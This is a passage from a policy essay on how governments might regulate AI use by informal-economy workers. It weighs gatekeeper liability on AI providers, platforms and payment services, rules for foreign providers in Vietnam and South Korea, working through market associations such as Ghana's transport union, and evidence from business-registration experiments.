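Gatekeeper schemes tend to fail because the gatekeepers are unreliable. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, wrote that the value of gatekeepers against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can avoid the honest ones. American immigration control, which also deals with work the state can't easily see, is a discouraging precedent. Employers must check that new workers have the right to work, and the law review article *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers* describes the attempt to enlist them as a "chronic failure". An employer who wants cheap labour has little reason to look closely at a document, and a worker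 refused by one employer can try another.

According to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), gatekeeper liability is justified only where adding it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is very hard to prove. That essay is about corporate wrongdoing, where the state can usually sue the company itself. Direct liability achieves so little against unregistered and penniless offenders that gatekeeper liability has to outperform a much weaker alternative, though it still imposes costs on everyone else.

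Kraakman's conditions apply only to *policing duties*, which require a company to watch its customers and turn some away. A state can also impose *product duties*, such as testing a credit-scoring app and correcting its errors. A company that breaks a product duty has done the wrong itself, so nobody has to catch a customer first. Achieng's customers would gain mainly from product duties on the maker of her app, while the victim of a cloned voice needs a company to police its customers.

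### Six places to apply pressure

The main candidates for regulation differ in what they know, what they can withhold and whether a local court can reach them. A hosted model runs on its provider's own computers.

| Company | What it can see | What it can refuse | Local jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider with a hosted model | Requests, answers and the account that sent them | A request or an account | Often weak, unless it has an office or representative in the country |
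| Cloud host | Who rents its computers and how heavily they use them; normally not what the software does | Computing power, which closes an app to all its users | Usually a foreign company, sometimes with a local subsidiary |
| App store | Who published an app, what they say it does and how many people install it; not what users type | A listing, in one country or everywhere | Usually a foreign company |
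| Messaging service | Phone numbers, the timing of messages and users' complaints; not the text of encrypted chats | An account, or a business's use of automated messages | Usually a foreign company |
| Telecom operator | Numbers, locations and data use, with a name where SIM registration works; not encrypted content | A line, or access to a website | Strong, because it needs a licence |
| Payment service | Who pays whom, how much and when; not whether AI was involved | A payment or an account | Usually strong, because it needs a licence |

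Most companies that can observe the AI are abroad, while domestic companies see only a phone number and a payment. Even the AI provider may not know who the users are. If Achieng's app sends her sales notes to a foreign model, the provider sees the app maker's account, which serves thousands of traders, and can't identify her. Regulators can still impose product duties, which don't require anyone to know her name. Policing is harder because a provider may hold a suspicious voice recording and a mobile-money company a suspicious transfer without either knowing that the two are connected.

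### The case from Grab

The same dependence can also benefit informal users. Anthony Tan is chief executive and cofounder of Grab, a Southeast Asian app for rides, deliveries, payments and loans. In *AI and the Informal Economy*, Tan (2026) says 78 per cent of the region's workforce is informal and thinks governments are wrong to treat this as a passing phase. He believes platforms can give informal workers credit, records and AI tools without first bringing them under registration, tax and labour law.

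Grab, for example, lends to drivers and merchants and already has records of what each of them earns through its app. It uses AI to assess from those records whether someone is likely to repay, bases the credit limit on their earnings, and deducts repayments in proportion to each day's income. In 2025 it lent US$3.2 billion, and 68 per cent of the borrowers had never had formal credit before. Half of the drivers who borrowed said they had come to Grab to avoid unlicensed lenders.

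Tan's other figures are less persuasive. Drivers' average earnings per hour online rose by 5.5 per cent in 2025, but he does not say whether that accounts for fuel costs or inflation, or how drivers outside Grab fared. One in four small businesses on the platform uses Grab's AI assistant, and he credits it with a 15 per cent lift in sales, but the merchants who adopted it may well have been the ambitious ones whose sales were growing anyway. He gives no interest rates or default rates for the loans.

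Tan has an obvious interest in his proposals. He asks governments to pay for AI training, and Grab already runs training courses, which over 1.5 million drivers used in 2025. He asks them to judge success by measures such as access to credit and the stability of earnings. Grab would score well on access to credit, and it describes financial services as one of the most significant pillars of its growth. He also asks them to unify AI rules across Southeast Asia, and Grab would rather deal with one set of rules than several. To his credit, he wants regulators to hold platforms to the same measures of success, and he praises Malaysia's Gig Workers Act of March 2026, which brings gig workers into the national social security programme without making them employees.

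Matteo Morgandi and David Alzate, who have less at stake, draw a firmer conclusion from the same facts in the World Bank's *Digital platforms*. They argue that platforms, unlike informal businesses, are traceable because they run on formal payments and record every transaction, and that governments should use those records to enforce the rules. They are writing about labour regulation, but the argument also applies to AI. For example, a regulator can ask Grab how its model uses a driver's earnings to set a credit limit.

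None of this reaches people who sell outside a platform. Achieng's stall is not on Grab, and the closest thing she has to such a record is her mobile-money account.

### Foreign companies and small markets

The premise that intermediaries have assets to lose is weakest for companies based abroad. A foreign AI provider may be worth a trillion dollars, but if it has no office or bank account in Kenya, the state may be able to collect almost as little from it as it could from Achieng.

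Some governments have responded by requiring foreign providers to name a local representative who can receive legal papers and answer the regulator. *AI ambitions test Vietnam's balance between innovation, state control* (Yoo and Dinh, 2025) reports that Vietnam's draft AI law of October 2025 would have required local legal representation from every foreign AI provider, and that experts warned its sweeping provisions could put off investors. MLex's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* describes a later, softer draft, which dropped the registration and local data storage requirements for foreign providers but introduced fines of up to 2 per cent of global revenue.

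Vietnam's final AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a contact point in Vietnam, but only those whose systems require certification before use must open a local business or appoint a representative, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *A Closer Look at Vietnam's New AI Law* (2026). The prime minister then rejected a proposed requirement for local operations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister signed decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence*. Digitimes' *Vietnam issues AI regulations* reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must appoint representatives by March 2027. That may be too confident, because the duty depends on how the government classifies their systems, and Tilleke & Gibbins find that the decree leaves its application to services supplied from abroad uncertain.

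South Korea requires a foreign company without an office there to name a domestic agent if it has 1 trillion won in revenue (about US$689 million), 10 billion won in AI revenue or a million average daily users in the country, according to Tech Policy Press' *South Korea May Regret Being First With New AI Law*. The article predicts that the rule will apply to only a few firms. The ministry has said that these include OpenAI and Google and that it will defer fines for at least a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

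The maximum fine for failing to name a representative is 30 million won (about US$20,000), according to FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?*, a guide from a compliance software company. That is 0.003 per cent of the revenue threshold. Digital Today reports that OpenAI has already named a representative under Korea's privacy law and says it will follow the AI law too. The fine is very unlikely to be the reason. A company that wants to keep selling in a rich country has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, and it would have much less reason to do so in a country where few of its users pay.

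Supporters of regulating intermediaries can reply that a threshold based on daily users would cover a free chatbot that half a country's traders use, while one based on revenue would miss it. Small countries could also adopt a common regional rule, which would put a bigger market at stake. That is one reason to take Tan's request for unified rules seriously, even though it suits Grab. He treats Southeast Asia's digital economy agreement as already in place, but in August NTU (2026), a university in Singapore, still described it as due for signing in November.

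The most promising response is to work through local buyers. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose that governments keep a register of the most advanced models and enforce it mainly by requiring third parties to use only registered ones, with fines for developers as a backup. They note that a company that registers normally has to name an agent who can accept legal papers. They did not design the scheme for small markets, but it might suit them. A Kenyan bank could risk its licence by using an unregistered model, so a foreign provider that wanted the bank's business would have to register. The scheme would miss the free app on Achieng's phone, because no bank buys it. To reach that app, the state would have to put pressure on the app store, as Nigeria has done with loan apps.

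### Poor customers and large fines

Even if the law reaches a company, making it pay for whatever its customers do will lead it to shut out too many innocent ones. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (Hamdani, 2002) explains why in the case of internet service providers. The provider bears the penalty when it lets a bad user through, but innocent users bear most of the loss when it shuts them out.

In an invented example, a mobile-money company earns 300 shillings a year from each small account, one such account in 5,000 belongs to a fraudster, and the law makes the company pay the full harm of 2 million shillings per fraudster. The expected penalty is 400 shillings an account, so the company does better to close all 5,000, giving up 1.5 million shillings in earnings to save 2 million. If the account is worth 1,000 shillings a year to each honest customer, over and above the fees, the other 4,999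 customers lose about 5 million in total, and the company bears none of that loss. People without a registered business or a fixed address are also likely to look risky to whoever designs the checks.

CDT (2012), an American digital rights group, takes this as a reason to avoid such liability altogether, while Hamdani would redesign it. In the example, cutting the penalty to 1 million shillings lowers the expected cost to 200 shillings an account, and the company keeps its customers. Hamdani warns that this works only where the company loses money with each customer or item it removes, as an auction site does when it takes a share of each sale. A mobile-money company that charges for every transfer also loses money this way, but the provider of a free chatbot earns next to nothing from a user in Nairobi and might close the account over almost any risk.

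For free services, it is better for the state to decide how much checking is enough. Lawmakers can specify the checks in advance, or courts can hold a company liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Either way, a company that has done what the law requires gains nothing by closing honest accounts.

A rule that punished AI providers only for misuse they knew about would give them a reason not to look for it. Two American court decisions gave online services the same reason. In 1991 a court let CompuServe off a defamation claim because it believed the company did not screen what users posted. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy, a rival that did, as a publisher with heavier responsibilities. Zittrain recounts that the second court acknowledged Prodigy might want to become more passive. Congress later passed a statute that overrode the Prodigy decision.

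### Closed accounts and appeals

Closing the account a street trader's customers pay into can hurt her more than any fine, and the harm is the same if the closure is a mistake. Grab's drivers are more exposed than most because Grab finds their work, records their earnings and lends them money. Tan says that Grab grants hardship relief case by case when a borrower's earnings stop, so Grab decides who gets it.

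Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, raises the general objection that private gatekeepers take over work usually done by public bodies but are not bound by the same duties. Laidlaw adds that older theory has treated the people subject to gatekeepers as sources of misconduct, with little attention to their rights. Rory Van Loo reaches a similar view in *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of American firms that must police other firms. He thinks the method offers promising tools to regulators who are short of money, but creates a large area of unaccountable power if badly designed.

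Supporters can answer that a state able to order a company to close accounts can also order it to give reasons, let a person review the decision and pay out any balance in the meantime. Morgandi and Alzate list protection against arbitrary disconnection among the common features of new laws on platform work. Kenya's draft bill has a clause on human review, though its wording puts the duty on the wrong party. This answer is convincing for payment services and telecom operators, which have local staff and a local regulator. But a trader who loses an account with a foreign chatbot will probably open another one or do without.

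### Users who go elsewhere

Kraakman's worry about wrongdoers who bypass the gatekeeper has a close parallel in file sharing. Zittrain describes how newer programs let people swap music directly, with no central service to sue or shut down. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed such software, but Zittrain thought the ruling had no practical effect on the software's use. He expected regulators to turn to the programmers next. Open-weight AI models pose a similar problem because anyone can download and run them without the developer's involvement.

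Which users would leave depends on the duty. Achieng has no reason to give up a scoring app just because its maker has to test it, unless the testing makes the app expensive. A fraudster whose hosted model won't clone voices has a strong reason to try another tool. So the objection seriously weakens the case for policing through AI providers but only slightly weakens the case for product duties.

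The fraudster still has to collect the money, usually through a domestic payment service. In the IMF's *Asia's New Opportunity* (2026), Sethaput Suthiwartnarueput, a former governor of the Bank of Thailand, writes that such a service can score each transfer for risk as it happens, show the sender the recipient's name, and ask for further proof of identity when a payment looks unusual. He would make the companies involved share the losses, so that those best able to stop a fraud have the most reason to do so. He warns that companies concerned only with their own liability may spend more on shifting the blame than on preventing fraud. These checks work whether or not the fraudster used AI, and they work on a market trader's account as well as on any other.

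## Working through associations, markets and community groups

A trader whose stall is on no national register probably still follows rules that somebody enforces. In many markets a committee decides who gets which spot. Transport unions decide which minibus loads next, and savings groups decide who may borrow. AI rules could work through these bodies, which already know their members and can punish those who break the rules.

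Members also have reasons to stay. WIEGO's *Defending SSE Amid Global Uncertainty* (2026), on the "social and solidarity economy", describes how cooperatives, associations and self-help groups let informal workers share costs, borrow and build some social protection where formal systems are out of reach. People who study the state can overlook such arrangements. In *Norms, Power and the Socially Embedded Realities of Market Taxation* (2023), a study of northern Ghana, Prichard and van den Boogaard criticise research on local taxes for relying on a formal picture of tax systems when day-to-day practice is often informal.

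### Stalls, routes and reputations

A market committee's strongest penalty is usually to take away a trader's pitch. Like the loss of a payment account, this penalty isn't limited to what the state can collect. The trader in the earlier example had 40,000 shillings to lose and would have paid 10,000 to comply, so the state had to catch a quarter of breaches to deter her. If her pitch is worth 200,000 shillings to her, because she would have to find new customers elsewhere, the committee needs to catch only one breach in 20. Her neighbours sit beside the stall all day and might well manage that, if the breach is the kind they can see.

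Expelling a trader for a missing notice would be cruel, so the committee may be more useful for cutting the cost of complying. It could give every trader the same printed card telling customers that an app helps decide who gets credit. Achieng would then meet most of her duty to inform customers at almost no cost.

Transport unions control access to routes and loading points. Savings groups rely on reputation, since a member who cheats loses her chance of a loan and her standing with the neighbours who run the group. AI may weaken the hold such groups have over their members. The World Economic Forum expects AI tools to build verifiable work histories for informal workers from client ratings and records of past jobs. A worker who could show such a history to any lender or customer would depend less on the group's approval and more on whoever ran the ratings.

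### Ghana's drivers and their union

The best-documented precedent is in Ghana, where the tax service began in 1987 to collect income tax from minibus and taxi drivers through their unions, mainly the Ghana Private Road Transport Union. *Taxing for the State?* (Joshi and Ayee 2002) describes how this came about. Ghana had almost no public buses, and private vehicles loaded at lorry parks that each served particular routes. The government needed revenue but was under pressure to cut staff, so it could not hire more collectors. It gave the union sole control of the lorry parks and let it employ guards to patrol them. Drivers needed the parks to find passengers, so the union could easily find the drivers there.

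Drivers had reasons to prefer the new arrangement. Previously they owed a lump sum in advance every quarter, whether or not they worked, and officials harassed those who did not pay. The union collected a small payment each day, and later each week, only when a driver was working, and kept 2.5 per cent. Joshi, Prichard and Heady (2012), in *Taxing the Informal Economy*, add that paying through the union gave drivers some protection from the police without making them individually visible to the state, which might have imposed other rules on them. The government extended the scheme to associations in 32 other informal activities.

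The union's power over drivers came partly from the government. Joshi and Ayee report that the ruling party also gave it subsidised inputs and loan guarantees, and that the union in return supplied transport for political rallies and spread government propaganda. GhanaWeb's *Wa transport union fulfils tax obligations* (1999) reports that the local branch's tax payments in the Upper West region rose from 52.5 million cedis in 1997 to 60.9 million in 1998, which a union officer credited to cooperation between union guards and police at road barriers. An AI regulator that hoped to use an association's authority might find that this authority came from the police.

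Joshi and Ayee found that the scheme raised significantly more than the old method but far less than it could have. The figures from its last years were disputed. In February 2002 the government's budget put the union's collections at 5.6 billion cedis against a projected 28 billion. Ghana News Agency's *GPRTU rejects budget statement* (2002) records the union's objections that the projection was for 2002, which had barely begun, and that the budget had ignored the money other transport associations collected. The union seems to have been right about the date, since Accra Mail's *IRS Expects 28b From Transport Sector* (2002) reports that the tax commissioner announced 28 billion as the target for the coming year. But all the unions together collected only nine billion cedis in 2002, about a third of the target.

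The commissioner blamed embezzlement by union executives, members who did not pay and deliberate delays, according to GhanaWeb's *Income Tax Sticker launched at Takoradi* (2003). She had complained the year before of fake receipt books. At the Takoradi launch, a union representative replied that some tax officials colluded with drivers. Joshi and colleagues also report that many associations were not run democratically and that larger businesses claimed to belong to the scheme to pay less.

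In July 2003 the tax service replaced union collection with a sticker that vehicle owners buy every quarter and display on the windscreen, where the police check it. The sticker raised 12 billion cedis in its first quarter, more than the unions had collected in all of 2002, according to Ghana News Agency's *IRS collects c12 bn from vehicle taxes* (2003). Higher rates cannot explain the increase, because the quarterly charge for taxis and small minibuses fell from 60,000 to 48,000 cedis (GhanaWeb, 2003). The figure covers only the first three months, when the police had just begun to enforce the sticker, so it shows little about later years, but Ghana still uses the sticker, according to Ghana Revenue Authority's *Vehicle Income Tax*.

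Joshi and colleagues defend the union scheme as a first step. They argue that drivers accepted the sticker without much resistance because the scheme had made small tax payments a normal expectation. That is plausible, although a lower rate would also have made the sticker easier to accept.

An AI regulator could copy the union stage more easily than the sticker stage, because nobody can tell from the front of a stall whether the trader uses a chatbot. The police can enforce a sticker because every minibus has a windscreen and has to use the road. The president of a cargo transport association, quoted by MyJoyOnline, wanted to keep the sticker because officers can see it and its expiry date, so they have less reason to deal with the driver.

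### The market company in Benin

Some markets already keep their own register. In Cotonou, Benin's largest city, traders in the main markets have to register with the public company that runs them. When researchers ran an experiment that encouraged informal businesses to register nationally, women were less likely than men to do so. *Encouraging micro and small enterprises to formalize*, a review of such trials by the research centre J-PAL, reports the researchers' suggestion that national registration appealed less to women in the markets because the market company already gave them some of the same benefits. Market traders usually also had representatives to turn to when they had trouble with officials.

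This is the researchers' interpretation, which they did not test separately. It cannot be the whole explanation, because women outside the markets also registered less often than men. The market company is also a public body, not a traders' association. Still, the finding suggests that a trader can be missing from the national register but present on a local one that she finds useful. An AI regulator could ask the market company to pass on a warning to her about a faulty credit app.

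If the regulator asked associations for lists of their members, traders might stop cooperating. Joshi and colleagues describe how Rwanda's Private Sector Federation, an umbrella body for businesses, carries out a business census that the revenue authority uses to find unregistered taxpayers. Unregistered traders who know this have a good reason to avoid the census-taker. In Ghana, by contrast, the drivers' union passed its members' taxes on to the state, which did not need to know who each driver was. A regulator does not need names to give warnings and training, so it could also work through associations without asking who their members are.

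### Taking up complaints

Some community groups already handle complaints about digital systems. In North Kivu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, displaced women often have to pass registration and identity checks to get humanitarian aid. When those checks fail, people tend to turn to local civil society organisations, which offer legal guidance, document grievances and press for accountability. This account comes from CNONGD, a Congolese member of the global civil society network Forus, in the network's report *The Illusion of Governance* (2026).

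The Forus article is more convincing about where people go for help than about whether they get it, because it doesn't say how many complaints were made or follow any of them to an outcome. Some of the obstacles it describes are ordinary paperwork and don't involve AI. The article ends with a system that rejects a displaced woman because it cannot read her face, but the article doesn't name the woman, the agency or the date, so the case is better treated as an illustration.

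Even a well-run group needs somebody to take its complaints to. Forus cites the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition disproportionately harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers, and thinks community monitoring could have exposed the harm far earlier. That may be right, but it was the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator with legal powers, that took action in 2023. Forus also wants technology companies that enter countries with weak regulators to invest in local civil society. The groups could use the money, but one that depended on an AI company's grant would find it harder to pursue complaints against that company.

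### What informal workers' organisations want

StreetNet International, a federation of street vendors' organisations, said in its *Message for International Day of Street Vendors 2024* (2024) that it represented more than 900,000 vendors in 55 countries. Before the International Labour Conference of June 2026, it published its position on platforms and the digitalisation of the informal economy (StreetNet International, 2026). The federation argues that platforms use algorithms to obscure who is responsible as an employer. It asks for transparent regulation of platforms, labour rights for self-employed people, a place in negotiations between governments, employers and unions, and taxes that come with rights.

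The statement doesn't mention AI by name and contains no demands about model testing or risk classes, but its description of vendors is relevant to AI law. StreetNet rejects the label "micro-entrepreneur" and calls its members own-account workers. Kenya's bill would treat Achieng as a deployer with duties to her customers, while StreetNet would treat her mainly as a worker who is owed duties by platforms and authorities. She can be both, since she depends on an app maker and her customers depend on her. But an association with StreetNet's outlook is unlikely to volunteer to police its members' compliance. A regulator who worked through markets would also be relying on municipalities and market administrations, which StreetNet accuses of evading their responsibilities to vendors.

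Workers' organisations can bargain with platforms over the algorithms that set gig workers' pay, assign their tasks, monitor them and determine whether they can keep working, according to Human Rights Watch's *AI Already Runs the Gig Economy* (2026). Bargaining does not require a conventional employer. WIEGO has published a brief on how street vendors in Zimbabwe moved from "battles" to collective agreements with local authorities. A foreign platform is harder to bargain with than a town council, which has to keep dealing with its vendors. Ghana's transport union won its privileges largely because a strike could have paralysed the economy, and few riders' associations have comparable leverage over a global company.

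### Leaders, outsiders and women

Associations can abuse the power that makes them useful. In Ghana, control of the lorry parks let one union dominate its smaller rivals, and its executives could embezzle the tax because drivers had to pay it through them. A market committee with authority over AI could abuse its power on a smaller scale, for instance by selling "approved" apps or threatening to report traders it disliked. Larger businesses may also have their own reasons to support such bodies. In Kenya, according to Joshi and colleagues, formal companies backed government efforts to tax the informal businesses they competed with, and even strengthened informal associations to make bargaining easier.

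There is contrary evidence from India, where the vendors' association NASVI surveyed its markets about bribery. Most vendors named the police as the main source of harassment, and some paid bribes six to ten times a month. Markets with strong vendor leaders had significantly less harassment, according to Ashoka, an organisation that supports social entrepreneurs. NASVI has an interest in showing that leadership helps, and strong leaders may emerge more easily in markets that the police already leave alone. Even so, the survey is a reason not to assume that vendors' leaders will also demand bribes.

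Women may do worse than men under rules that look neutral. *Do Tax Policies Discriminate Against Female Traders?*, based on a survey of 451 traders in 12 Nigerian markets, found that flat taxes penalised women, who earned less than men but paid the same. It also found that male collectors harassed traders more than female collectors did. A flat market-wide levy to fund AI training would penalise women in the same way, and sending a committee of men to inspect phones would very likely lead to more harassment than sending women.

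Many informal workers belong to no association. StreetNet's 900,000 vendors are fewer than one in 2,000 of the world's informal workers, although most informal workers are not vendors. Regulators could not easily reach the rest through ordinary trade unions. *Irreconcilable Differences*, an interview study, reports that Ghana's formal unions have tried and failed to recruit informal workers with their traditional methods and structures. StreetNet complains that such unions often keep informal workers out of national negotiations.

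### What an association could do about AI

Associations have the least control over what people do alone on a phone. A market committee cannot watch a trader clone a voice at home the way a union guard could watch a minibus leave the lorry park. The fraudster may not even be a trader, and the committee can take nothing from someone who has no pitch, route or loan to lose. Joshi and Ayee saw a similar limit for tax, judging that the Ghanaian approach had most scope in services where businesses are visible to the public.

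Associations are better placed to protect members from fraud than to catch fraudsters. A savings group that meets every week can warn members about the latest voice-cloning scam and agree that nobody sends money because of a phone call alone. The group needs no legal power to do this, and members are more likely to believe a treasurer they know than a government text message. Associations could also run training at their meetings, using material from a regulator or a provider.

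Traders could also choose software together through their associations. One trader cannot make an app maker explain how it tested a credit score, but an association choosing an app for 500 members could refuse to recommend any that came without test results. App makers would then have a commercial reason to provide them, whether or not the law required it.

Pooling complaints can reveal a pattern that no member could see alone. Suppose 100 women and 100 men from one market apply to the same lender, which approves 40 of the women and 60 of the men. If the lender treated both groups alike, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The association would have good grounds for a complaint, but it could not tell whether the lender's model was unfair, because the men might have had higher sales or older accounts. Finding out would require comparing women and men with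 similar records and testing how the model scored them. The lender has those records, but a market committee has neither the legal power to demand them nor the staff to analyse them.

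## Do small businesses register when it is made easier?

A licence or register for AI deployers depends on each business identifying itself to the state, whereas a market association can help its members choose an app without giving the state their names. Governments have long tried to get small businesses to sign up for ordinary business registration, and economists have tested what persuades them. In most of these tests, they randomly assigned businesses to different offers and compared how many in each group registered.

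Many of the reforms to business registration go back to the economist Hernando de Soto, who argued in 1989 that burdensome entry rules keep small firms out of the formal economy. If he is right, simpler and cheaper registration should bring them in. By 2009, three quarters of the countries in the World Bank's Doing Business survey had made registering a business easier in at least one way.

### Paying the fee in Sri Lanka

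De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2012), in *The demand for, and consequences of, formalization among informal firms*, tested de Soto's idea in Colombo and Kandy, Sri Lanka's two largest cities. University students went door to door and found 520 businesses, each with one to 14 paid employees, whose owners said they had not registered with the divisional office that gives a business its legal identity for tax.

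The researchers randomly split the businesses into five groups of about 104 and gave nothing to one group. Owners in the other four got a brochure explaining how to register and the advantages and drawbacks of registering. One of these groups could also claim a refund of 1,000 rupees, slightly more than the average fee. Owners in the other three could claim 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 rupees (about US$88, US$175 and US$350), depending on their group, if they registered within a month. For the median business, these payments equalled about half a month's to two months' profit.

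Before the offers, 61 per cent of owners said they would register if somebody else paid the fee. Of the 104 businesses offered a refund of the fee, only one registered, compared with two in the control group. Cash payments worked better, with 16 businesses registering for 10,000 rupees, 13 for 20,000 and 30 for 40,000.

Many businesses never received the offer meant for them, usually because they were found to be registered already. Among those that did, 17 to 22 per cent registered when offered one of the two smaller payments, and 48 per cent when offered the largest. The 30 businesses that registered for the largest payment were 29 per cent of all those assigned to it.

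The researchers went back to the 29 owners who had turned down 40,000 rupees to register. Fourteen had started to register but needed the consent of whoever owned the land they worked on, often the government or a temple. Six wanted more time or had misunderstood the offer, and one of them then registered. The other nine thought 40,000 rupees was too little to make registering worthwhile, and two of them registered when the researchers doubled the offer. IZA World of Labor's *Formalization of jobs and firms in emerging market economies through registration reform*, a summary for policymakers, states that the firms without land problems registered once they had more time or money, but only three of those 15 did.

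Only 13 per cent of owners thought the initial cost of registering was high, but 46 per cent expected to pay tax or see more of the tax inspectors, and 24 per cent feared having to pay into their workers' social security funds. The fear about social security was mistaken, because those funds have a separate register and the two offices do not formally exchange information. Owners of small businesses could easily assume that joining an AI register would also expose them to tax, even if the law kept the register separate from the tax office.

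The team also found that 106 of the 415 businesses assigned to an offer had already been registered in some form. Some owners had misunderstood the question. Others held a certificate in the name of a relative who no longer ran the business, or for a different address. Registers of shops go out of date in this way, and a register of AI use would probably do so faster, because a trader can change apps in an afternoon.

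Registration did little for most of the owners who took the money. Their average profits were higher over the next two and a half years, but largely because a few firms grew fast. Owners who registered advertised more, used receipt books more often and trusted local government more, but they were no more likely to win government contracts, use a bank account or get a loan.

### Visits, bank accounts and the tax office

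Information alone has failed elsewhere too. In Bangladesh, according to J-PAL, a campaign that taught owners how to register did not make them more likely to do so. In Colombia, researchers combined free registration with meetings where local chamber of commerce staff explained it. Invited businesses became 5.5 percentage points more likely to operate formally, but the difference had disappeared a year later. Some owners had apparently tried operating formally and decided against it.

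The largest effort to sell registration on its benefits took place in Cotonou, Benin, where the government had introduced a free legal status for small traders that took one day to obtain. Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues (2016), in *Can Enhancing the Benefits of Formalization Induce Informal Firms to Become Formal?*, studied 3,596 informal businesses there. They left 1,197 alone and offered the rest one of three packages:

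| Package | Businesses | Rise in registration over two years |
|---|---|---|
| A visit from an adviser, who explained the status and helped with the forms | 301 | 9.6 points |
| The visit, plus business training and help to open a bank account | 899 | 13 points |
| All of that, plus help in disputes with the tax office | 1,199 | 16.3 points |

Two per cent of the businesses that the researchers left alone registered. Leaflets with a short spoken explanation made no difference. The businesses most likely to respond to the packages had male or better-educated owners, or already resembled formal firms. The researchers calculated that even if the government had approached only those businesses, at most 27 per cent would have registered.

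The packages were also expensive, at between US$1,200 and US$2,200 for each additional registration, while the average business made US$79 a month in profit. Those that registered had less trouble with tax officials and paid less tax, thanks to a temporary exemption, but they gained no customers and their profits did not rise significantly. Ulyssea and colleagues add that when the researchers later gave out the same information without the highly qualified staff, it had no effect. A ministry that hoped to copy the result would need to hire good advisers as well as distribute the information.

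Malawi is the exception. Benhassine and colleagues report that 75 per cent of the businesses that researchers helped to join a company register there obtained a certificate, but similar help had no effect on registration for tax. J-PAL's account suggests that owners wanted the certificate but did not want to deal with the tax office. Help with registration alone did not raise profits, but businesses that also got information about a business bank account and help to open one went on to earn 20 per cent more, so the account seems to have made the difference.

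Evidence from Peru gives some support for separating licensing from tax registration, which are separate steps there. When one district of Lima made its municipal licence quicker and cheaper to obtain, the number of businesses that got one rose from 1,758 in the year before the reform to 8,517 after it, according to IZA World of Labor. Other changes in the district may have contributed, since this is only a before-and-after comparison. In a separate experiment in Lima, a subsidy for the licence led 10 to 12 per cent of businesses to get one, though De Mel and colleagues note that the researchers lost touch with over half their sample.

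### Brazil's two reforms

Brazil's programme for entrepreneurs with at most one employee first made registration free and later cut their taxes substantially, so the effects of the two changes can be compared more cleanly. Free registration had no effect on how many were formal, while the tax cut raised formalisation by about 11 per cent, according to Ulyssea and colleagues.

In *Do lower taxes reduce informality?*, Rocha, Ulyssea and Rachter (2018) attribute the increase in formal businesses to existing informal businesses registering, rather than to new businesses opening or formal ones surviving longer. They calculate that the government lost more revenue by cutting taxes than it gained from the newly registered businesses.

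J-PAL cites another study, of a Brazilian programme with the same components, that found a 76 per cent rise in registrations. Neither study assigned businesses at random, which may partly explain why the two estimates differ so much. Even a large rise would not settle whether such a programme is a success because, as VoxDev points out, new registrations can add to public spending if the people who register become eligible for subsidised social security.

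Some reforms may attract mainly people who are starting a business. When Mexico cut the time for municipal registration from 30 days to two, the number of registered firms rose by about 5 per cent. IZA World of Labor attributes most of that rise to new firms, but another team, using different data, concluded that most of it came from existing firms. If new firms respond more readily, an AI register might work best by asking people to join when they register a business, though it would still miss those who never register.

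Floridi, Demena and Wagner combined the results of such studies statistically. They found some indication that more businesses register when governments raise the benefits of being formal, but the evidence is thin, according to the International Institute of Social Studies' *A meta-analysis of formalization interventions targeted at informal firms*. Sri Lanka's cash payments and Benin's packages fit that pattern, and both cost more than a government would be likely to recover.

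### Inspectors in Belo Horizonte

Few researchers have tested the opposite approach of making it harder to stay informal. De Andrade, Bruhn and McKenzie (2013) did so in *A Helping Hand or the Long Arm of the Law?*, a study in Belo Horizonte, the capital of the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The survey catalogue IHSN describes the design. Researchers listed more than 10,000 businesses street by street, compared the list with the official register and found 7,852 that were probably informal. They randomly assigned these to five groups. They left one group alone, gave another information, and gave a third free registration and an accountant's help. The city was to send inspectors to each business in the fourth group, and to a neighbour of each business in the fifth.

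Information, free registration and the accountant did not increase registration. The inspectors told owners that they would be fined and closed down unless they had registered by the next visit, 30 to 45 days later. This did increase registration, but published accounts differ widely on how much. J-PAL reports a rise of 2 to 4 percentage points, and Ulyssea and colleagues report 21 to 27.

Both figures describe the same result. The smaller one covers every business that the researchers assigned to an inspection, including those that no inspector reached. The larger one estimates the effect on businesses that received a visit because of the assignment. The two are linked by a multiplication:

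effect of being assigned = effect of a visit × rise in the chance of a visit

Dividing the smaller figures by the larger gives the share of businesses assigned to inspection that got a visit they would not otherwise have had, about 10 to 15 per cent. For example, if the city assigns 1,000 businesses to inspection, 130 of them get such a visit, and the visit leads 24 per cent of those to register, that is 31 businesses, or about 3 per cent of the 1,000.

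The larger figure better reflects the effect of an inspection that takes place, but the smaller one is more useful to a ministry deciding whether to fund a campaign, because it allows for the businesses that inspectors will not reach. The campaign raised registration by about half, from a base of between 5.6 and 7.5 per cent, though J-PAL notes that most of the increase came from businesses that were already partly formal. Inspecting one business had no effect on its neighbours in the same street, so a city could not expect inspections of a few stalls to lead others to register.

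Some of the businesses that the inspectors shut had also reopened by the follow-up survey, according to a World Bank brief on the experiment. The brief suggests that more inspections would pay for themselves through tax, though the city would have to share the revenue with the state and federal governments. An AI inspectorate would collect no tax, and fines on people with few assets would bring in little.

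Officials in Bangladesh visited randomly chosen businesses to explain the penalty for not registering for tax. Only those with higher revenues responded. Mexico's labour inspections target informality within registered businesses by checking whether employers hide workers.

### Three explanations and 1,000 businesses

Economists have three explanations of why businesses stay informal, and each predicts a different response to policies that make registration easier. De Soto's view is that informal businesses are productive enough to be formal, but the cost of entry keeps them out. The parasite view is that they could survive in the formal economy but earn more by avoiding taxes and regulations. The survival view is that people with few skills run informal businesses to get by, and that these businesses are too unproductive ever to be formal.

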